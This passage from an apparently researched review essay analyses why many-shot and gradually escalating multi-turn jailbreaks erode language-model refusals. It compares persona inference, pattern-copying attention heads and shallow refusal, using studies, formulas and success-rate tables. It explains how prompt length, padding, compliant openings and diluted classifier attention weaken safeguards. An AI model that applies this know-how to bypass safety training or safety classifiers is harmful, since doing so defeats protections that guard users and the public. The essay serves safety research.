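| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The percentages fell by 39 to 57 points over the first five further replies, and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45. Salmani and Lewis counted the replies at each point in the conversation separately and continued after the first unsafe one. If a model had a constant, independent chance of failing at each turn, the percentages would have stayed flat, so the fall is better evidence of a real change than a running total would be.

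The share of safe replies can fall over a conversation even if the model's resistance doesn't gradually weaken. Suppose the chance of a first unsafe reply is the same at every turn, but after one unsafe reply the model usually gives more. The share of safe replies would still fall as more conversations reached their first unsafe reply. In that case, the earlier text would matter mainly because one unsafe reply makes the next more likely.

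Salmani and Lewis also found that the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the model's replies got worse. This suggests that the replies did not get worse because the requests became blunter. However, a message that looks safe can still pursue a harmful aim, and the researchers do not attribute the change to the number of turns alone. They used only two requests and one classifier.

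### No power law in turns so far

Nobody appears to have shown a power law in the number of turns, like the one Anthropic found in the number of examples. Researchers have found power laws in the number of separate attempts at a jailbreak, but these can arise without any change in the model.

If one request has a chance p of succeeding at each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the power law to differences between requests. To take a simple case, suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a large collection of requests. The average share that has still not succeeded after k attempts is

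average of (1 − p)^k = 1/(k + 1)

For large k, the fraction of requests that still haven't succeeded after k attempts very nearly follows a power law. Half remain after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. The fraction falls slowly because the easy requests succeed almost at once and leave the hard ones.

The power law disappears when none of the requests are very hard. In one set of tests, Llama 3 8B eventually complied with every request, and its curve fell faster than any power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that a limited set of requests follows a power law only until the hardest request dominates, and then an exponential. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for weak attacks and an exponential for strong ones.

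If someone finds a power law in the number of turns, it might come from repeated tries at a mixture of easy and hard requests. Anthropic's many-shot curve avoids this problem because it plots the probability of a fixed reply to one prompt, with no repeated tries.

### Newer models

Under the strictest conditions in *MT-JailBench*, with ten messages and three judges in agreement, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o and 18.3% of requests to GPT-5. The best of the five methods reached 25.2% on GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues warn that results for commercial models may partly reflect filters and monitoring around the model.

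Owiredu-Ashley tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all more recent than GPT-5. Four of 15 conversations produced a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. In these cases the framing of the request seems to have mattered more than any build-up. With so few conversations, the true success rate could be from about 8% to 55%. The attacking model was trained only on single-turn examples and tended to drift from its goal in long conversations, so it was poorly suited to gradual escalation.

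Developers report mostly steady results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, though some replies were longer and more detailed than they should have been. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Both reports compare a new model with an older one, so they don't show how often an escalating conversation succeeds.

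In *TAF-MED*, published in August 2026, the share of conversations that turned unsafe after a safe first reply ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Mini's share was 70.9%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though GPT-5.4 Mini gave more unsafe first replies (33.8% against 25.8%).

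## The case that the model updates its guess about who is speaking

In February 2026 Marks and colleagues published the fullest statement so far of the character-inference view, which they call the "persona selection model". It treats safety training and jailbreaks as two cases of the same process. Training gives a model evidence about what the Assistant is like, and the prompt gives it more. If this is right, a hundred invented rude replies in a prompt affect the model in roughly the same way as rude training examples, but only for as long as the prompt lasts.

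### Many versions of the Assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to write as all sorts of people, so it also learns a range of ways a speaker labelled "Assistant" might behave, including being helpful, rude or manipulative. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as shifting probability between these possibilities. Suppose developers train the model to answer an insult with a patient reply. This shifts probability from versions of the Assistant that would have snapped back to versions that would have been patient. After many such examples, the patient versions hold nearly all the probability, but the model still has a distribution over versions rather than a single fixed Assistant.

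The conversation then further changes how likely the model considers each character. On this account, the invented exchanges in many-shot jailbreaking provide "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". The model still takes the speaker to be the Assistant, but it revises its guess about what the Assistant is like until a version that refuses very little becomes the most likely one. An assistant that grants every request need not be spiteful, so a prompt full of granted requests should bring out a rather different character from a prompt full of insults.

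The opening of a reply can be evidence too. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to start its reply agreeably. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then infers that the Assistant is probably complying and continues in the same way. This would also explain why Llama 2 became more likely to comply as the Crescendo researchers included more of its own previous reply in the context.

Marks and colleagues don't explain every jailbreak this way. Some models comply with harmful requests when the prompt includes a particular string of near-gibberish, which researchers find by automated search. Marks and colleagues doubt that any model takes the gibberish as evidence that the Assistant is compliant. They compare the effect to getting a novelist drunk, where the character is supposed to be the same but the writing goes wrong. Assistants asked to repeat one word over and over have also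 failed, eventually producing text that resembles their pretraining data and doesn't seem to be any character's answer to the request. So a failure late in a long context does not by itself show that a new character has appeared.

These exceptions are plausible, but they make the account harder to refute, because its defenders could call any jailbreak that doesn't fit a bug. It would help to have a way to tell which jailbreaks are bugs before seeing the result.

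### How complete the account is

In its summary of the work, Anthropic is confident that the persona selection model captures an important part of how current assistants behave. Marks and colleagues are less sure how much it leaves out and whether it will stay accurate as post-training grows. Post-training expanded a good deal in 2025. They did not find the persona selection model a worse guide to behaviour by the end of the year, but they present this as an impression rather than a measurement.

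They also think it is too strong to say that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text, with different weights on its hypotheses. In an experiment that counts against this strict version of the idea, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and let the model continue the user's message. One task was a dice puzzle that the model tends to prefer, and the other was a harmful request. The model wrote the outcome leading to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. A pure predictor should have written the two about equally often, as the base model typically did across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that was meant to be the user's.

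Post-training also seems to create some internal patterns of activity that the base model lacks. In one study these made up less than 1% of the patterns examined, but they often involved assistant-specific behaviour, including refusal. This gives some support to the weakened-refusal view, because if refusal depends partly on machinery that post-training built separately, a long prompt might bypass that machinery without changing the character.

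Much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues offer comes from training rather than prompts. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and even gave the number of US states as 38. In another, models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people. The proposed explanation is that the model infers what sort of speaker would produce the text it is trained on.

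A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Marks and colleagues also posted their essay, objected that the theory could have accommodated the opposite result. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better, so if the models had stayed friendly, supporters of the theory could have said that the models had correctly inferred a careless programmer. The reply was that the insecure code in the experiment looked egregious rather than careless, and that a failure of the bird experiment would have been hard to reinterpret. The commenter conceded that the bird experiment was harder to explain away.

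The objection seems right that the theory lacks numbers fixed in advance. Bayes' rule needs prior odds and a likelihood ratio, and someone who chooses both after seeing the result can explain nearly anything. The theory would be easier to test if it included numerical predictions, such as how many examples a prompt must contain before the model's behaviour changes.

### A theorem about long prompts

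Three years earlier, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had worked out how long a prompt would need to be under certain assumptions. They treat the model as a weighted sum of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part. In terms of rudeness, the probability that the model gives to any stretch of text is

P(text) = w × P_rude(text) + (1 − w) × P_polite(text)

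Here w is the weight of the rude part before the model has read anything. Once it has read a prompt, the odds of rude to polite become

w / (1 − w) × P_rude(prompt) / P_polite(prompt)

This is Bayes' rule again, with prior odds on the left and a likelihood ratio on the right.

To get a guarantee, Wolf and colleagues need two further assumptions. One is that the rude part stays rude whatever text it has read. The other is that the two parts remain distinguishable: each further sentence written by the rude part must add, on average, more than some fixed amount β to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, however many sentences came before. There is then always a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour to within a margin ε of the rude part's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The number of sentences that is enough to do this is

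(1/β) × [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Suppose w is one in a million, β is 2 (so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 7), and ε is 0.1. Then nine sentences are enough. If training makes the rude part another million times less likely, so that w is one in a trillion, it takes 16. The number of sentences needed depends on the logarithm of w, so even a very large reduction in w adds only a few.

If the assumptions hold, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that still has some probability after training, provided the prompt fits in the context window. Training could prevent this by removing the behaviour entirely, but not by making it very rare.

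A language model gives a probability to every whole text. If those probabilities are written as a weighted sum of two parts, the updating of the weights in this proof follows by algebra. Such a split always exists, but the proof makes the more demanding assumption that in some split the rude part stays rude after every possible prompt and each sentence keeps adding evidence at full strength. That is close to assuming that the model contains a stable rude character, so the theorem cannot be used to show that it does.

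Wolf and colleagues also consider a weaker version in which each new sentence provides less evidence as the prompt grows, which changes how the required length depends on w. The two parts need not be characters. They might correspond to different sources of training text, such as hostile forums and polite reference works, so a defender of the pattern-learning view could accept the whole proof.

### The same theorem in a conversation

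Wolf and colleagues extend the result to conversations, where the assistant's replies also count as evidence. Early on, a reply most likely comes from the well-behaved part, so it shifts the odds back towards politeness. If a user demands an insult and the assistant politely declines, the refusal stays in the transcript and makes the next refusal more likely. To be sure of success, the user has to add enough extra text to outweigh everything the assistant has written.

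This fits some of the tests described earlier, which suggest that refusals left in a conversation strengthen later ones. The theorem predates those tests, which makes the match a little more impressive, but the pattern-learning view fits them too.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, using the trait of agreeableness. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a finished model, so they trained a disagreeable copy to stand in for the badly behaved part. They then gave the original model increasing amounts of the copy's text. The original model's behaviour worsened along an S-shaped curve, with the change coming after roughly three sentences, which was close to what they had calculated from their fitted values. Some of the sampled replies showed the bad behaviour and others were attempts to avoid it, as one would expect from a weighted mixture.

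The stand-in makes these figures hard to interpret. Comparing the disagreeable copy with the original gave an estimated β of about 20, which means a single sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. One sentence can hardly reveal that much about a speaker's character. The copy probably also differed from the original in style, and the estimate would include that difference.

When they repeated the experiment with the base model, β was about five times smaller. This led them to conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, so each example of it would be stronger evidence. They leave the idea for others to test.

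### Predicting the crossover point

The theorem guarantees that some prompt will work, but it doesn't predict how a given model will respond to 10 examples or to 50. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula that does:

log odds of the character = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The odds compare the character with everything that is not that character, and the logarithms are natural ones.

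The simplest term is b, the log of the prior odds, which is strongly negative for a character that post-training has suppressed.

The term a·m represents activation steering, a technique that pushes on the model's internal activity. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for answers that match a trait and for answers that don't, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the difference to the model's numbers as it writes makes its answers fit the trait more often, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. (Lu and colleagues pushed models towards or away from the Assistant in much the same way.) The strength of the push is m, and a is how strongly the model responds to it. In the formula, a push changes the prior odds because its effect is the same whatever the prompt contains.

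The last term is the evidence from N examples. If every example counted in full, as it did with the telephone caller, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But then the negative log-likelihood would eventually fall exponentially, whereas Anthropic measured a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by a discount, N^(−α), which gives N^(1−α). There is no discount when α is 0. When α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. γ sets how much the examples count overall.

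Bigelow and colleagues took the form of the discount from the measured curves, not from Bayes' rule. A discount can be reasonable when examples repeat one another, but the researchers have not shown that repetition is the reason for it here.

The crossover point follows in a few steps. The log odds there are zero:

0 = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Moving the first two terms to the other side gives

γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)

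Dividing by γ and undoing the power gives the crossover point, N*:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Take an invented model with b = −6, which makes rudeness about a 1-in-400 possibility at the start. Let a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N* is the square of 6 − 2m:

| Push towards rudeness (m) | Chance of rudeness, no examples | Chance of rudeness, 16 examples | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
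| −1 | 0.03% | 2% | 64 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 12% | 36 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 4 |

Each step down the table adds 2 to the log odds. A push of m = 1 makes little visible difference with no examples in the prompt, but with 16 examples it takes the model from mostly polite to evenly balanced. A push of m = 3 makes the odds even without any examples.

### Testing the formula

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about personality. The sets covered psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked the model whether it would make a certain statement. "Yes" fitted the character for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so to do well the model had to take account of what each statement meant rather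 than repeat the word it had seen most often.

They tested 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, at 33 strengths of push. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and recorded the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". They then fitted a, b, γ and α to the average results for some strengths and used the formula to predict the results for the strengths they had left out.

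The curves were S-shaped, as the formula requires, and a push towards the trait moved the curve towards fewer examples. Within a moderate range, the push and the examples added together in log odds. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on the held-out data was 0.98, averaged over the five traits. For crossover points it was 0.97. The results were similar for two other models of about the same size:

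| Model | Correlation, probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was again 0.98 with Llama 3.1 70B, although this model took on the characters after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science.

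The additive effect is the most informative of these results. Many processes produce an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, but there was no obvious reason to expect that a push on the model's internal activity would shift that curve by a predictable amount. This shift suggests that the examples and the push act on the same quantity inside the model, or at least on quantities that the model combines in a simple way. On the character-inference view, that quantity would be the model's guess about who is speaking.

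The correlations are less impressive than they look. When probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 along a smooth curve, almost any formula with the right general shape will correlate highly with them. The held-out data came from the same traits and model as the fitted data and differed only in the strength of the push, so the formula often interpolated between strengths it had already been fitted to. A harder test would be to fit the formula on some traits and use it to predict the crossover point for another trait before running the experiment.

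The formula also describes averages over many prompts. Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data, and compare this to crowds whose average judgment is better than most members' judgment. The character-inference view predicts that the odds shift gradually on each prompt. A smooth average cannot confirm this, and the same limit applies to Anthropic's curves.

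Very strong pushes made the answers drift towards 50%, or chance level, even with many examples in the prompt. One small model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to pushes. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it may represent the traits differently, or that their method failed to find the right direction. They haven't yet tested how pushes and examples combine in the most capable models.

Every personality test had two possible answers and two hypotheses, that the character was present or that it was absent. The persona selection model describes a distribution over many versions of the Assistant, and a prompt might shift weight to several of them at once. A murderer, an actor playing a murderer and someone bored by the questionnaire could all give the same psychopathic answer to a yes/no question, and the formula treats them as one character. The experiments also didn't include real conversations,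 in which the model writes its own earlier replies, so they apply much more directly to many-shot jailbreaking than to Crescendo.

The hardest result to use as evidence for character inference comes from a task that doesn't involve personality. Bigelow and colleagues had the model label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, after showing it examples in which the labels had swapped meanings. The model needed many more examples to learn the swap than to take on a character, but the formula still predicted its answers with a correlation of 0.96. The researchers describe their subject as belief in "latent concepts", and a character is only one kind of concept. A model can update its guess about what "positive" means in this prompt without also guessing who is doing the labelling.

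## The case for explanations without a character

If a model can learn swapped labels from a prompt without guessing who did the labelling, perhaps it can also pick up rudeness without guessing that the speaker is rude. The pattern-learning view holds that this is all that happens in many-shot jailbreaking. Its supporters can point to a known component of language models that continues patterns, and to a short calculation in which such a component produces a power law.

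### Heads that continue a pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier in the text to the token the model is processing. A head scores each token so far and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes a vector (a list of numbers) from each token and passes on the weighted average of these vectors.

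An induction head continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned a cat sitting on a mat. When "The cat" appears again, an induction head makes "sat on the mat" more likely. In small models, this takes two heads. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the record "cat". When the current token is "cat", the second head finds the token with the matching record, "sat", and raises its probability. This works even for sequences that never occurred in training, as long as the earlier text is a fair guide to what follows.

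This mechanism doesn't require a speaker. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in two-layer transformers, using a minimal task that involves learning new associations from the prompt. The task contains no people to learn about, but the network still develops the head.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how heavily larger models depend on induction heads by switching those heads off. Without them, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

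This is good evidence that the heads are responsible for in-context learning on artificial sequences. But a prompt with a hundred different insults contains few exact repeats, so to continue it, a head would have to match something more abstract, such as a question followed by an insult. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads play a major part in this broader kind of learning, in both small and large models. The 3-billion-parameter model kept some of its ability without them, though, so larger models may well have other means too.

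### A power law from a single head

In an appendix to its paper on many-shot jailbreaking, Anthropic works out what would happen if one attention head gathered the information from all the examples and passed it to the final question. The head can attend to two things: the examples, and a special token that marks the start of the text. Say that the start token has score a₀ and every example has the same score, a₁. The standard conversion from scores to weights raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With n examples, the weight on the start token is

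e^(a₀) / (e^(a₀) + n·e^(a₁))

Dividing top and bottom by e^(a₁), and writing c for e^(a₀ − a₁), gives

c / (n + c)

Each example gets a weight of 1/(n + c), so the examples together get n/(n + c). The constant c measures how strongly the head favours the start token over a single example. If v₀ is the vector from the start token, the head's output (leaving out a fixed transformation that doesn't affect the argument) is

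c/(n + c) × v₀ + n/(n + c) × (average vector of the examples)

For a prompt full of insults, v₀ stands for the model's usual manner. With more examples, the output moves away from v₀ towards what the examples have in common.

How fast the output approaches its limit depends on how much the examples vary. If they are exact repetitions, they all contribute the same vector, v, and the output differs from v only because some weight remains on the start token. That weight is c/(n + c), which shrinks as 1/n once n is much larger than c.

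More often the examples differ. Anthropic gives the harmless case of a prompt that pairs banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red, then asks about the sky. Each pair contributes the shared task, "name the colour", plus something of its own, such as "say red". These individual differences partly cancel in the average. By the central limit theorem, the error that remains in an average of n independent items shrinks as 1/√n. This is slower than 1/n, so in a long prompt it becomes the larger of the two errors. With c set to 10:

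| Examples | Weight on the start token | Weight on all the examples | Error in the average of varied examples (one example = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 90 | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 990 | 1% | 99% | 3% |

The last step of the derivation covers how the rest of the model turns the head's output into a probability of misbehaving. A small enough error in the output changes this probability proportionally, so the probability approaches its limit as a power law, with an exponent of 1 for exact repetition and 1/2 for varied examples. Taking the negative logarithm keeps the exponent and adds a floor, so the derivation arrives at the formula that Anthropic fitted to its measurements without referring to a speaker.

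The assumptions are strong, though. A real model has many heads, which don't score every example equally. Anthropic left testing the mechanism to later work. The toy model also allows only two exponents, whereas the measured exponents grew with model size.

The square-root case has a further problem, because 1/√n is the typical error on a single prompt. Varied examples are as likely to push the output too far one way as the other, so over many prompts these errors should mostly cancel, leaving a remainder that shrinks roughly as 1/n. Anthropic's curves are averages over many prompts, so the toy model seems to predict an exponent near 1 for them in both cases. The derivation is best taken as proof that a power law can arise without a speaker, so the power law can't be cited as evidence for one.

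### Harmless tasks and swapped labels

Trivia and logic puzzles follow the same form of curve as insults, so supporters of pattern learning can also appeal to simplicity. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) found significant gains on ordinary tasks when they increased the number of examples from a few to hundreds or thousands. If the general ability behind these gains also explains the insults, there is no need to assume that the model is guessing who is speaking.

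Anthropic also swapped the speaker labels in its examples, so that the insulting answers appeared under the user's label. The attack still worked, and seemed if anything more effective. This fits the pattern-learning view, on which the important thing is that an insult follows a question, regardless of the label. But a defender of character inference can say that the examples are now evidence about the speaker called "user", whom post-training never taught to be polite. Anthropic suggests a third reading, the weakened-refusal view, on which the altered format was unlike anything in the model's safety training. The result therefore fits all three views.

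### Refusal that rests on a few words

The weakened-refusal view starts from the fact that most safety training uses short, ordinary chats. Research on how refusal works shows why refusal learned in those chats might be fragile.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The researchers then started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma 7B. So a base model becomes nearly as safe as a safety-trained one when its reply starts with a refusal.

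They also compared the probabilities that trained and base models gave to each token of existing harmful answers. The probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens and were close after that. When given the beginning of a harmful answer, the trained models finished it more than half the time, but they almost never produced a harmful answer without one.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to training. People who write example replies don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it rarely gets feedback on how it continues after any other opening.

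If refusal is this shallow, a many-shot prompt only has to make "I cannot" less likely at the start of the next reply, and it contains a hundred replies that don't open with those words. The model then writes the rest of the harmful answer much as the base model would have. The base models' behaviour also fits the character-inference account of opening words, since these models had learned from ordinary text how people continue once they have begun to refuse.

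These models are old, and shallow refusal isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with staged training, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also recovered better from a harmful opening.

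A model that fails to refuse may still carry the information that a text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through replies, and examined the model's internal activity there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at this marker the longer they ran, but the difference was much fainter at the ordinary words of the reply. This fits the weakened-refusal explanation, in which the model keeps the information but fails to act on it. However, the marker also labels the speaker as the Assistant, so inserting it may shift the model's guess back towards the Assistant.

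### Length without bad examples

In Anthropic's tests, every added example also made the prompt longer, so its curves mix the effect of more examples with the effect of length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* varied the two separately, using 50 clearly harmful requests and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The researchers filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges, and found that the attacks' success rate changed with the length of the prompt rather than the number of exchanges.

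The researchers then changed what the exchanges contained. In the Llama models, safe questions and answers led to at least as many harmful replies as harmful ones did. So did a single repeated exchange and, in several cases, meaningless placeholder text. This is the best evidence for the weakened-refusal view, because placeholder text contains no information about the speaker's morals and no pattern of bad behaviour to continue.

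In the main tests, however, the prompts also began with an instruction meant to get round the model's refusals. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have made the models worse at resisting a bad instruction, which is a narrower effect than causing misbehaviour on its own. The attack's success rate also rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew longer, which would be unexpected under any of the three views.

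The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite. Harmful examples made it more likely to give harmful replies and safe ones did not, as both character inference and pattern learning predict. Post-training made the model more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to safe ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, which may have protected it against harmful examples but not against the effect of length alone. The researchers consider the mechanism unexplained.

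Later tests suggest that length alone does not consistently lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

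Long padding also made some agents worse at harmless tasks, and Grok 4 Fast's score on these fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals weren't caused by safety training. A model in this state seems to be failing generally, which fits poorly with many-shot jailbreaking, where models get better at the task in the examples as the prompt grows.

### Attention spread thin

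Attention weights add up to 1, so the more tokens a text has, the less attention each one gets on average. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, programs that label text as safe or unsafe, by hiding an unsafe passage in neutral text from Wikipedia. The classifiers caught 76% of the unsafe passages in texts of about 250 words, but only 25% in texts of about 32,000. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution by the neutral text and a smaller part from length itself. In the six classifiers whose internals the researchers examined, attention to the passage dropped by a factor of three to five.

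Classifiers are not assistants, so this is only an analogy. It suggests why safe filler might weaken a model's safeguards more than harmful examples do, as it did in the Llama models. Harmful examples may repeatedly signal that the subject is dangerous, while safe filler makes the final request a small part of a mostly harmless prompt.

Something similar may happen to instructions in a conversation. Developers often begin a chat with a system prompt, a passage that tells the model how to behave. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B Chat talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an order to always reply in French or always reply with joy. At each round, they replaced the user's message with a test question to see whether the model still obeyed.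 Average obedience across 200 conversations declined steadily over the rounds.

Li and colleagues also tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model across 12 conversations. The share of its attention that went to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply. Simple dilution would have produced a smooth decline with every token. They call fading attention a hypothesis about the cause because they had only observed a correlation.

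They also found that, over the eight rounds, the model began to follow the other copy's instruction. If it had only forgotten its own instructions, it should have gone back to its default manner. The other speaker's text must therefore have had some effect of its own, either as a pattern to copy or as evidence about how people talk in this conversation.

Fading attention also explains less about why a model stops refusing than about why it stops speaking French. The instruction to speak French is only in the prompt, but safety training has changed the model's weights, which don't change as the conversation gets longer. Fading attention could weaken refusal only if refusal depended on something in the text, such as a safety instruction in the system prompt or the wording of the harmful request.

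### Two levels of one process

Defenders of character inference can accept most of this, because an attention head is a mechanism and a guess about the speaker describes what a mechanism might be computing. Similarly, one person can describe a pocket calculator's circuits while another says that it is adding, and both can be right. Bigelow and colleagues take this approach, citing the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. They offer their formula as an account of behaviour and leave open which algorithm inside the model does the updating.

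The toy model is surprisingly friendly to this reply. Suppose we want to estimate how often a telephone caller makes rude remarks, instead of choosing between a rude caller and a polite one. A standard Bayesian method starts as if we had already heard c remarks, of which a share p were rude. After n real remarks, of which a share r were rude, the estimate is

c/(n + c) × p + n/(n + c) × r

These are the same weights that the attention head gave to the start token and the examples. With c = 10 and p = 10%, ten rude remarks in a row raise the estimate to 55%. So a head that averages its examples could be doing Bayesian updating about how rude the speaker is. But the formula is the same whatever the vectors stand for, so the head could equally be updating an estimate of something unrelated to the speaker, such as the colour of the sky.

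As it stands, this reply fits any finding, because a defender could call any component that researchers find "the machinery of the guess". It becomes testable if the defender also claims that the model uses the same mechanism for examples of a speaker's behavior and descriptions of the speaker. A prompt could describe the next speaker as notoriously rude without quoting any rude remarks. If the heads that respond to rude examples are the machinery for guessing about speakers, switching them off should also weaken the effect of the description. If the description works just as well without them, the model has one process for continuing patterns and another for working out who is talking.

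Another test is to compare the effects of fifty copies of one insult and fifty different insults. If a copying head is responsible, the copies should make that insult much more likely and have little effect on others. If the model is inferring who is speaking, both should make all insults more likely, but the different insults should have a larger effect because each copy after the first adds little evidence about the speaker. Researchers could run both tests on models with public weights.

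In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, pushing on the model's activity usually worked in only one layer or a few, so the relevant heads should feed into those layers. They also found that a push calculated from prompts with several examples worked less well than a push of the same strength calculated from single questions. One would expect the reverse if examples build up a belief that the push acts on, and the researchers have no explanation yet.

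In their simplest forms, the three views lead to different expectations on most points:

| | Character inference | Pattern learning | Weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape of the curve** | The odds of the new character rise with each informative example, and the crossover point depends on the prior odds | A smooth power law of the same form as for harmless tasks | Success depends on length or unfamiliarity more than on the content of the examples |
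| **Spread to other traits** | Examples of one trait bring out others that the same sort of person would have | Mostly the behaviour in the examples and close relatives of it | More compliance with requests the model would normally refuse, but no new rudeness about Cantonese opera |
| **Internal activity** | A signal for the Assistant weakens step by step, starting before behaviour visibly changes | Heads attend to the examples and pass on the task, with no change needed in any signal for the speaker | The refusal signal weakens or stops affecting the reply, and the signal for the Assistant stays put |
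| **Effect of safety training** | Lower prior odds for bad characters, so the attack needs more examples but each counts as before | A higher starting point, with the speed of learning unchanged unless in-context learning itself suffers | Training on long and gradual inputs should remove most of the problem |

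## Whether the shape of the curve favours either explanation

An attention head that averages its examples can produce a power law, so the curves Anthropic measured fit the pattern-learning view. They are harder to explain by character inference, because a model that chose between two characters by applying Bayes' rule exactly would produce a curve that is not a power law at any point. Each way of reconciling Bayesian updating with the data changes what the character-inference view claims.

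### Exact updating between two characters

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the speaker is a rude character rather than the polite Assistant. The prompt contains curt remarks, each twice as likely to come from the rude character, so after n remarks the odds are 2^n to 10,000. The researcher then measures the probability of an outright insult. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that the rude character would always give the insult at this point and the Assistant never would. The probability of the insult is then just the probability that the speaker is rude:

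| Curt remarks | Probability of the insult | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.38 |
| 13 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.0095 |
| 25 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

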